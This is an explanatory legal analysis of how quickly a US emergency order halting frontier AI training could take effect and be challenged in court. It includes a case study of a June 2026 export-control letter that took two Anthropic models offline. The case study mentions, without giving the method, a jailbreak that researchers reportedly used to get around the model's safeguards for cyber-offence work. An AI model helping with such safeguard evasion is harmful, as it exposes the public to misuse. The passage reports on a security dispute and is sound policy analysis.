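# How fast an emergency order to halt AI training could take effect while it is challenged in court

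## What an emergency halt order is and when it starts to bind

An emergency halt order is a binding command from the US government to an AI developer to stop training a model, or to stop giving people access to one, because officials think that continuing is too dangerous. During training, a developer runs a model on thousands of chips for weeks or months and adjusts the numbers inside it until it performs well. Stopping a run is technically easy, because engineers can save a copy of the half-trained model, end the job, and restart from the copy if the government later allows it. The legal side is harder, because some developers would probably go to court. The time between the government's announcement and the end of the last training run would then depend on the statute behind the order, how fast judges act, and whether the firms obey while they wait.

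Congress has passed no law for halting AI training in an emergency. A president who wanted to do so quickly would have to use older laws on defence production, foreign commerce, exports or radio. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, reviews eleven groups of such powers and concludes, in short, that they could not add up to a full system of AI oversight. But a single order lasting some weeks is much narrower, and several of these powers could at least give one a legal basis to argue in court.

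A threat to issue an order is not itself an order. On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the head of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought the threat might work without ever reaching a court. Even if so, it put Anthropic under no legal duty. A pause that developers agree among themselves is not an order either. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives firms a defence against antitrust suits over agreements the President has approved, and the Institute for Law & AI lists an agreed pause in larger training runs among its possible uses. Firms would join such a pause voluntarily, whereas a halt order is meant for firms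 that would not.

### The example order

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday federal officials serve an order (the "example order") on five developers, A, B, C, D and E. For 60 days, it bars each of them from any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, the total calculation that goes into a model. Developers A to D are headquartered in northern California, and E is headquartered in Texas.

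The Friday evening timing is realistic. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026 and switched off two models for everyone within hours. The two states matter because different courts sit in them and can rule differently on the same order.

The most important feature of the example order is its 60-day length. A lawsuit against the federal government commonly takes many months to reach a final judgment, so the order would probably expire before any court had finally decided whether it was lawful. The rulings that mattered most in practice would be provisional ones made in the first few weeks. If a judge suspended the order for 14 days, the government would lose 23 per cent of the halt. A second 14-day suspension would bring the loss to 47 per cent, even if the government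 won every later argument.

### Declaration, service, stop and ruling

Four separate things would have to happen for the President to halt AI training, and they could be days apart. News reports of such a weekend would very likely carry one headline saying that the President had halted it.

Declaring an emergency may change less than any other step, despite drawing the most attention. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President can declare a national emergency to gain access to certain statutory powers that Congress has reserved for emergencies. He has to specify which statutes he means to use. Nobody outside the government has to do anything until he or one of his officials gives an order under one of those statutes.

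A declared emergency can go unused for AI purposes for years. On 1 April 2015, President Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity directed from abroad. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on that declaration for a plan to make American cloud-computing companies report foreign customers who train powerful models. The Commerce Department published a proposed rule, which is not binding, on 29 January 2024, nearly nine years after the declaration, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts.

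An emergency declaration is not enough to stop a training run, and the government can issue some orders without one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President may currently use the main powers of the Defense Production Act when he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", subject to some findings about scarcity. Export controls also need no new declaration.

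Service is the delivery of the order to the firm. The order binds from its effective date, which its drafters can set as the moment of signature, a specific time or the moment of receipt. In the example order they chose receipt, so the duty to stop begins at 6 p.m. on Friday for all five developers. If they had written "effective Monday at 9 a.m.", the firms would have had the weekend to go to a judge and could have kept training until then without breaking any rule.

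An emergency halt order binds a firm once the firm has a legal duty to obey it. For anyone worried about the model, the order takes effect only when training has ended. No statute can end training by itself, so the firm's engineers must end the runs that the order forbids. With five developers, training could stop at five different times.

The ruling is a court's decision to suspend or enforce the order. It can come before training stops or long afterward, and there can be several conflicting rulings as one court overrides another.

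Suppose the President declares an emergency on Wednesday. All five developers lawfully continue training on Thursday. At 6 p.m. on Friday officials serve the order, and A ends its run by 9 p.m. E keeps training, sues in Texas, and at noon on Saturday persuades a judge to suspend the order for E. The order bound E for 18 hours but never stopped its training, while A has been idle since Friday night. E was also in breach for those 18 hours, and disobedience is a crime under a law such as the Defense Production Act.

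### Filing a lawsuit suspends nothing

A federal order binds from its effective date unless a court suspends it. Filing a lawsuit does not suspend the order, so if E's lawyers file their complaint at 6:05 p.m. on Friday, E has the same duty at 6:06 p.m. as it had before.

Challenging a federal order in court does not generally suspend it. Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies act and how courts review them, allows a court to postpone the effective date of an agency's action to prevent irreparable injury. Judges would have little need for that power if filing suit already suspended the action. In the Hobbs Act, which sends challenges to some agencies' orders straight to the appeals courts, Congress stated explicitly that a petition does not by itself suspend the order. German administrative law has the opposite default. An objection or a suit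 ordinarily suspends an official order there, with exceptions that include cases where the authority justifies immediate enforcement. American law does have an automatic freeze in bankruptcy, where a debtor's filing stops most creditors at once, but Congress made no such general provision for people who challenge federal orders.

This difference decides which side has to hurry. Under the German rule, the government would spend Friday night trying to justify immediate enforcement, and the developers could train while it tried. Under the American rule, the order binds until a judge blocks it, and the government doesn't have to do anything more. The developers have to find a judge, explain a technical business that the judge may know nothing about, and show why the court should step in before it has heard the whole case.

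Officials can give up some of this advantage. Section 705 also allows an agency to postpone its own action during a lawsuit if it finds that justice requires it, and government lawyers quite often promise not to enforce a new measure for a week or two so that both sides can write proper briefs. Such a delay does the government little harm in an ordinary dispute. But officials who had just publicly called a training run an emergency could hardly agree to let it continue for two weeks without undermining their own case, so the developers could not count on a delay.

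The default rule requires firms to obey the order while they challenge it, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Rozenshtein, following the lawyer Charlie Bullock, expects that a company under a Defense Production Act order would obey under protest and go to court immediately. If he is right, the government would need to do little else to make the halt take effect. If a firm chooses to risk disobeying, the rule establishes only that the firm is breaching its legal duty.

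### The courts, and what they can order quickly

Federal courts have three levels. A case normally begins before a single judge in one of 94 district courts. The district court for northern California covers the area where developers A to D are based, and one of the four in Texas would cover E. The losing side can appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals, where three judges usually hear the case. Appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit and appeals from Texas go to the Fifth, and neither court has to follow the other's rulings. The highest level is the Supreme Court, which ordinarily takes months to decide a case. It also has an emergency docket for urgent applications, which it usually decides on short written briefs without oral argument.

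Interim relief is any court order that governs the two sides until the case is over. The fastest kind is a temporary restraining order (TRO), which a district judge can grant within hours or days, sometimes after hearing only one side. It usually lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can renew it once. A preliminary injunction comes after a hearing and lasts until final judgment, unless a court changes or reverses it. A stay suspends a government order or another court's ruling. A developer might ask for a stay of the halt order, and the government, if it lost, might ask a higher court for a stay of the judge's decision. An administrative stay is brief and gives the judges time to read the papers before they decide whether to grant a longer stay. Courts enforce all their orders through contempt, the power to fine or jail people who disobey them.

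Disobeying an order is contempt only if a court issued it. At 6 p.m. on Friday no court has issued an order, so a developer that ignores the example order can be breaching a statute but cannot be in contempt. The government would have to get a court order before it could threaten contempt.

Relief for one developer may not help the other four. An ordinary injunction protects only the firms that asked for it, so if E alone wins one, A to D remain bound. A universal injunction stops the government from enforcing a measure against anyone, including people who never sued. Vacatur sets aside the agency's action itself, leaving nothing to enforce. The example order's effect on the industry therefore depends on which kind of relief the judge in Texas grants.

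### Four instruments, compared on timing

Four statutes come up most often as a possible footing for a halt order.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War and gives the President broad powers to direct private industry for the national defence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if he has declared an emergency that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company as soon as it receives the letter. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lawyers often call section 606 after its place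 in the US Code, gives the President emergency control over radio stations and certain devices.

| Instrument | Declared emergency? | Who signs | Notice and comment? | When it binds | Review under the APA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | No | The President, or an agency head with delegated power, such as the Commerce Secretary | Not for an order to a named firm. A regulation needs 30 days for comment, which the agency can waive for an urgent temporary one | On receipt, or at the time the order sets | Yes for an agency's order; no for the President's own |
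| IEEPA | Yes, with a foreign source | The President; Treasury or Commerce carries the order out | No, in practice | At the time the executive order sets, which can be the same day | Yes for what the agency does; no for the President's own order |
| ECRA "is informed" letter | No | An official of the Bureau of Industry and Security | No | On receipt | No, under 50 U.S.C. 4821 |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Yes, by proclamation | The President | No | At the time the President's order sets | No for the President's own order; probably yes for an agency that carries it out |

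The choice among the four instruments makes almost no difference to when an order binds, because all four can bind on the day they are signed. Federal agencies usually have to go through notice and comment, in which they publish a draft rule, let the public respond, publish a final version and normally wait 30 more days before it applies. That takes months at the least, but the government can avoid it under all four statutes. For example, on 26 August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent the chipmaker Nvidia an "is informed" letter that required a licence for sales of certain chips to China and Russia, effective immediately, as the Institute for Law & AI describes.

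The instruments differ much more in how well they fit a training halt. Fit affects speed indirectly, because a judge who has to rule on a Saturday on whether a developer is likely to win will decide more easily if the statute plainly has nothing to do with the case.

Of the four, IEEPA and section 706 look the weakest. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it is unclear whether IEEPA's exceptions for "information" and "informational materials" cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A more basic problem is that when an American company trains its own model on its own chips in the United States, there may be no foreign party involved. The Supreme Court has also recently struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on IEEPA. Section 706 covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation within a very wide band of frequencies and are suitable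 for use as navigational aids. The Institute sets out an argument that a data centre full of networked computers meets that description, but calls such a use of the act completely unprecedented. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) briefly rejects both statutes as a basis for compulsory government vetting of models, which would burden developers less than a halt, on the ground that courts would probably not accept such stretched readings.

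An "is informed" letter is legally quick but poorly suited to stopping training, because it controls exports. Under the deemed-export rule, however, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The bureau could therefore, in principle, bar a developer from letting its foreign researchers work on a run. The rest of the staff could lawfully continue, though at some companies the loss of those researchers might stop the run in practice.

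The DPA comes closest to authorizing a halt order. Title I contains a priorities power, which puts government contracts ahead of other orders, and an allocation power, which lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary for the national defence. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to apply these powers to AI. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or it could order companies that fail them to give other work priority over dangerous models. The second would in effect be a halt order. The Institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thinks it unlikely. During the Covid pandemic, officials used the priorities power to get more masks and ventilators made, and the Biden administration never invoked the allocation power.

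Lawyers disagree about how much weight that history should carry. In the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favoured the government, but noted that the government has barely used the power since the Korean War and that courts distrust large claims built on vague text. Ball and Frazier find nothing in the act that clearly authorises compulsory vetting. The Institute for Law & AI is less troubled by the objection that the DPA is for producing things, not restricting them, but it was responding to criticism of Biden's reporting rules, which rested on a separate information-gathering power in Title VII. A ban on training would be much harder to defend. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot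 otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. Chips might pass that test, but a model that the government wants no one to finish seems a poor fit.

### The DPA's expiry date

Congress renews most of the DPA for fixed periods. Its main powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them, almost certainly until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated 2 August, replaced the September date with 11 December. President Trump signed a stopgap funding law in early September, on Wednesday the 2nd according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) or on the 3rd according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Trucker lists defence production among the authorities that the law extends, and the funding itself runs to 11 December.

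The 72-day extension leaves little room for a 60-day order. If officials serve the example order on Friday 9 October 2026, it ends three days before the DPA's powers do. If they serve it a week later, it runs past that date, and the developers could argue that it lapses when the statute does. Congress may well renew the act again. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), written at the end of October, lists the options for the wider funding law: full-year bills, another short extension into January or March 2027, or a mix of the two. A partial government shutdown is still possible if none of these passes.

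A longer renewal of the DPA could require the President to have a declaration in place before he uses the priorities power. In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 for a bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the DPA to 2031 and confine the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. If the bill became law, the President could sign the declaration in the same minute as the order, so this step would not delay him on Friday evening, but the developers' lawyers could challenge the declaration as well as the order.

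### Who signs, and what that does to a lawsuit

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a company fighting a federal order can ask a court to set aside an agency's action as arbitrary, contrary to law or the product of a faulty procedure. It can also ask the court to postpone the action under section 705 while the case is pending. Two rules can make the APA unavailable, which leaves the company with fewer legal grounds for a challenge.

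The Export Control Reform Act exempts officials' functions under its export-control provisions from both the APA's procedural requirements and its chapter on judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). The recipient of an "is informed" letter can still go to court, but it has to argue that the letter violates the Constitution or that the department plainly exceeded the authority Congress gave it.

The second argument seldom works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company asked for a preliminary injunction against its place on the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington held that, because APA review was unavailable, the company had to show that the department had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. The company failed to do so. Constitutional claims have a better record in this field. The Institute for Law & AI notes that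 courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restrained speech in advance. The institute's analysis suggests that restrictions on model weights would probably be easier to defend than restrictions on source code, since weights tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. Developers would have an even less direct speech argument against a ban on training, because they would have nothing finished to publish.

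The other rule comes from *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census and sued over the way officials had counted federal employees overseas. The Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, so courts cannot review his own decisions under that law. Congress had not mentioned him in the definition, and the justices would not include him by implication. They left constitutional challenges open.

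*Franklin* does not let the President shield a halt order from legal challenge just by signing it himself, because presidents rarely carry out their own orders and a company can sue the official who does. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the steel companies sued his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, and won in the Supreme Court without relying on the APA. If the President signed the example order, the developers would lose their easiest arguments against his own decision, and they would probably sue the Commerce Secretary over whatever the department did to apply it.

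The letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the government the best protection from a quick ruling, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in the United States. An order under the DPA has a better claim to cover the training itself, but if the Commerce Secretary signs it, developers A to E can challenge it in court on Friday night and rely on the full APA.

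## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

An "is informed" letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models on 12 June 2026. This is the closest the government has come to issuing a halt order to an AI developer. The letter concerned access to finished models, so it is an imperfect guide to a ban on training, but we can use actual times from the case in place of some guesses about the example order.

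### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. A small group of partners working on cyber defence got Mythos 5, which has fewer of these safeguards. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

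On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials tried for hours on Friday to get Anthropic to withdraw the model but failed.

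The account of what happened next comes from only one side. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Fortune (2026) also reports a 90-minute deadline. It would have expired at 2:30 p.m., but Fable 5 was still available hours later.

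The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. In the terms of the example order, that is a little over four and a half hours from service to stop. The letter came only about a day after Amazon's call, partly because the Commerce Department did not wait for other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026).

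If these accounts are right, Anthropic resisted the government's requests for most of Friday, let a deadline pass, and then obeyed a letter within hours. The most likely explanation is that the letter created a legal duty backed by penalties, while the phone call was only a demand. The government could perhaps have created that duty sooner, because the regulation behind the letter lets officials give this kind of notice orally if they follow it with written notice within two working days. If an authorised official had invoked the regulation at 1 p.m., the duty might have begun more than four hours earlier.

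### The letter and its legal basis

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to send either model to any other country or to give any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Unlike the example order, the letter had no end date and would remain in effect until the department replaced or withdrew it.

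Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the department's first use of the statutory provision against a commercially available AI model. The regulation let the department act by letter, and the statute presumably helped justify controlling a kind of product that was not on any export list. The Biden administration had written a list entry for model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule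 that contained it.

Neither provision fits the letter very well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that section 744.22 covers specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas Lutnick's restriction applied to people of every foreign nationality. He also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models would assist. The department had sent "is informed" letters fairly regularly before, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the breadth of this restriction was new.

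A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The deemed-export rule applies only when a company releases technology to a foreign national, but someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers to prompts and never the weights. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this weak, because the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled software even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

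Anthropic therefore had a respectable argument that much of the letter was unlawful, and it obeyed anyway.

### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

American citizens could still lawfully use Fable 5 after 5:21 p.m., but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

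The order restricted only some users, but Anthropic shut the models down worldwide, probably more because the order took effect immediately than because of its wording. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built an identity check and kept many of its American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly describes enforcing such distinctions between users quickly as nearly impossible for a widely distributed software product. If officials make an order take effect the same evening, they may have to accept that a cautious firm will stop more than they asked it to.

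The example order would be easier to obey exactly, because each developer knows how much compute its own runs use and can end only those above the limit. There would be less reason to expect the same overshoot.

The letter also covered Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including people who had built the models and kept them running. Rozenshtein warned that a control of this kind could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw. The department restored the affected employees' right to work with Mythos 5 on 26 June, two weeks later.

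### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

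Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists worries about unauthorised Chinese access among the other reported motives. Some people blamed Anthropic for giving a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version without White House permission, and others thought the administration was simply continuing a quarrel with the firm.

Anthropic responded the same night with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After more than two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written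 code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model the company tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

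The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question, but much of it comes from the company's own tests. The government had still not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, so it may have had information that would change that assessment. A judge asked to suspend the order on Friday night would have had even less evidence, only a letter that gave no reasons and the company's assurance that the risk was small.

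### Who went to court

Anthropic does not appear to have sued over the letter. It was willing to take the administration to court, and was already doing so in Washington and California over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". At least one of those cases was continuing in November 2026, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June, Anthropic published its disagreement with the letter, complied, and sent technical staff to meet Commerce Department officials the following Monday.

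One of Anthropic's customers, a legal software company in San Jose called Legion LegalTech, did sue. It filed its case in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the letter. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. The complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick was among the defendants, and Anthropic was not a party. Asked about the suit, Anthropic said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

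Legion asked the court to vacate the directive and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the department had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also relied on IEEPA and the APA, and argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials" protected by IEEPA. Because the Export Control Reform Act rules out APA review, Legion's strongest argument would probably have been that remote access may not be an export.

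No court seems to have ruled on any of these questions. The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit once access returned, as Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Legion's suit suggests that a halt order could reach court even if all five developers chose not to fight it. But an outsider would probably be slower to sue than a developer. The text of the June letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and Legion filed a week later. A customer would also find it harder to challenge a halt in training. Legion lost a tool its engineers were using that day, whereas a customer of developer A would lose, at most, earlier access to a model that did not yet exist.

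### How the controls came off

The department lifted the controls in two steps. On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On Tuesday 30 June he announced that the department had withdrawn all the controls in the first letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement and Anthropic's confirmation. Users began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

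The controls had lasted 18 days, so the whole dispute could have begun and ended within the life of a single renewed TRO.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company says it works in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to new models that matter for national security, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and compute for joint research. Fox Business reported that it was unclear which of these changes or assurances had persuaded the department. The negotiation gave the government several commitments that it might have struggled to obtain by order.

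### How far this carries over to a halt in training

The June case is good evidence that a large developer can obey a written order within hours, and that it may choose to do so rather than go to court immediately, even if it has a decent legal argument against the order. But this is a single case, and several of its features made obeying easier than it would be under the example order.

Anyone with an account could see whether Fable 5 was working, so the government would have known within minutes if Anthropic had left it on. A halt to training is harder to check, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether or not the company has stopped the run. If Developer E told officials on Friday night that its run had ended, they would need some way to verify it.

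The order also did limited harm to Anthropic, which lost its newest product three days after launch but went on selling all its other models. The company had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, so it had a strong reason to avoid a long public fight with the government. Another firm might be more willing to fight, especially if it faced 60 days without its main training run.

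The June letter also did not test what happens when several firms receive the same order. Anthropic did not have to worry that a rival under the same restriction would win relief from a friendlier judge and carry on. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government separately asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Under the example order, by contrast, A to D would each have to decide whether to stay idle while E was in court in Texas.

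Perhaps the largest difference is that in June the government objected to a particular flaw, which Anthropic could offer to fix. Rozenshtein observed on 15 June that both sides had signalled they wanted a quick end to the dispute. The government wanted one because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Officials who halt training because they think the next generation of models is too dangerous to build would have no similar fix to request, and they would want the full 60 days. A developer that stopped training on Friday and asked for talks on Monday would be much less likely to reach an agreement, and so would have a stronger reason to ask a judge for a TRO.

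## Temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions

A developer that wanted to resume training before the example order expired would first ask a district judge for a TRO and then for a preliminary injunction.

### From complaint to first ruling

E's lawyers would file a complaint that names the defendants and sets out the legal claims. They would file it together with an emergency motion, a brief, and sworn statements from employees about what the order had stopped and what that was costing. Federal courts accept electronic filings at any hour, so a fast team could file on Friday night.

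The sworn statements would be hard to write well in a few hours, and a party can lose a case if they are weak. In March 2026 a judge denied a request by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to suspend a California law on disclosing training data. The judge objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

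The court then has to find a judge. The clerk's office normally assigns cases at random during working hours. On a Friday night, E's lawyers would have to call the court's emergency number, and a duty judge might hear the motion before the case had a permanent judge.

The hearing would probably take place by telephone or video over the weekend. President Trump signed his first travel ban late in the afternoon of Friday 27 January 2017. Lawyers for two Iraqi men sued early on Saturday, and at about 9 p.m. that day a judge in Brooklyn barred the government from deporting people it was holding at airports under the ban. In 2020 another judge heard TikTok's lawyers by telephone on a Sunday morning and blocked a ban on new downloads that evening, a few hours before it was due to begin.

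Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs both TROs and preliminary injunctions. The University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* reproduces the rule, which allows a judge to grant a TRO without notice to the government only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the government could respond. The developer's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and the reasons the court should not require it. The developer could hardly meet these conditions, because Justice Department lawyers can be reached even on weekends. Few judges would also want to lift an emergency security order after hearing only from the company.

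The judge needs good cause to renew a TRO for another 14 days, though the government can agree to a longer extension. The 14-day limit formally applies only to TROs issued without notice, but courts tend to treat any TRO that runs much longer as a preliminary injunction, even if the judge calls it a TRO. If E did win a TRO without notice, the government could ask the judge to dissolve it on two days' notice, or less with the judge's permission. The court would also have to hear the motion for a preliminary injunction before nearly all its other work.

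Rule 65 requires the side that wins the order to provide security, which is money to compensate the other side if the court later decides that it should not have granted the order. The federal government is exempt when it seeks the order, but E would not be. No bond could cover the catastrophe that officials feared. Judges often set a token amount in suits against the government, although the White House told agencies in a March 2025 memorandum to demand security. Arguing about the amount might take up part of the hearing but would be unlikely to delay the ruling.

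On the first weekend, the judge could deny the TRO, leave the government's order in force, and schedule a quick hearing on the preliminary injunction. Judges often take this middle course between granting and refusing relief. In the second week, the government would file its evidence, the developer would reply, and the judge would hear both sides. Expedited schedules vary a lot in length, however. In a case that xAI brought in Minnesota in July 2026, the judge described as expedited a schedule that gave the state 12 days to respond and xAI five more to reply, with a hearing on the 19th day. On that timetable, almost a third of the example order's duration would pass before the injunction hearing.

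### The four-part test

To get a preliminary injunction, a developer would have to show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Judges generally apply the same test to TROs, with less evidence in front of them.

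**Likelihood of success.** Under the Defense Production Act, developers would argue that Congress let the President direct production, not prevent it. They would have fewer arguments against an "is informed" letter, because the APA does not apply. Courts also disagree about how strong a case must be. The Ninth Circuit lets a plaintiff get an injunction by raising "serious questions" about legality if the hardships tip sharply in its favor, whereas the Fifth Circuit requires a substantial likelihood of success. Developers A to D might therefore get an injunction in California with a case too weak to get E one in Texas.

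Before *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit allowed plaintiffs with strong legal claims to get a preliminary injunction by showing only a possibility of irreparable harm. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely.

Suppose E's run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each. If they sit idle, E loses $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million in two weeks. Courts do not usually treat lost money as irreparable, because the losing party can repay it later. But the federal government is immune from most claims for damages, and the APA does not allow them, so E might never recover anything. Some courts treat a loss as irreparable for that reason alone. Others also require that it threaten the survival of the business, which E would struggle to prove. The order would let E use the same chips for smaller runs or to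 serve customers, so the government could argue that the actual loss was far below $4.8 million a day.

A lost lead over competitors is harder to value in dollars, which helps the developer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010) explains that, in the Fifth Circuit, economic harm can count as irreparable when its dollar value is especially difficult to establish. But the example order stops all five developers at once, so none of them falls behind the other four. E would have to argue that it would lose ground to foreign laboratories, or to American ones that the order left out, and a judge might find the effect of a 60-day halt on E's position too speculative.

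If one developer wins early relief, the others become more likely to win it too, even if the first ruling does not legally apply to them, because their argument becomes much stronger. For example, if E resumes training on Saturday, A can tell a judge on Monday that a government order is causing it to lose ground to a specific rival every day.

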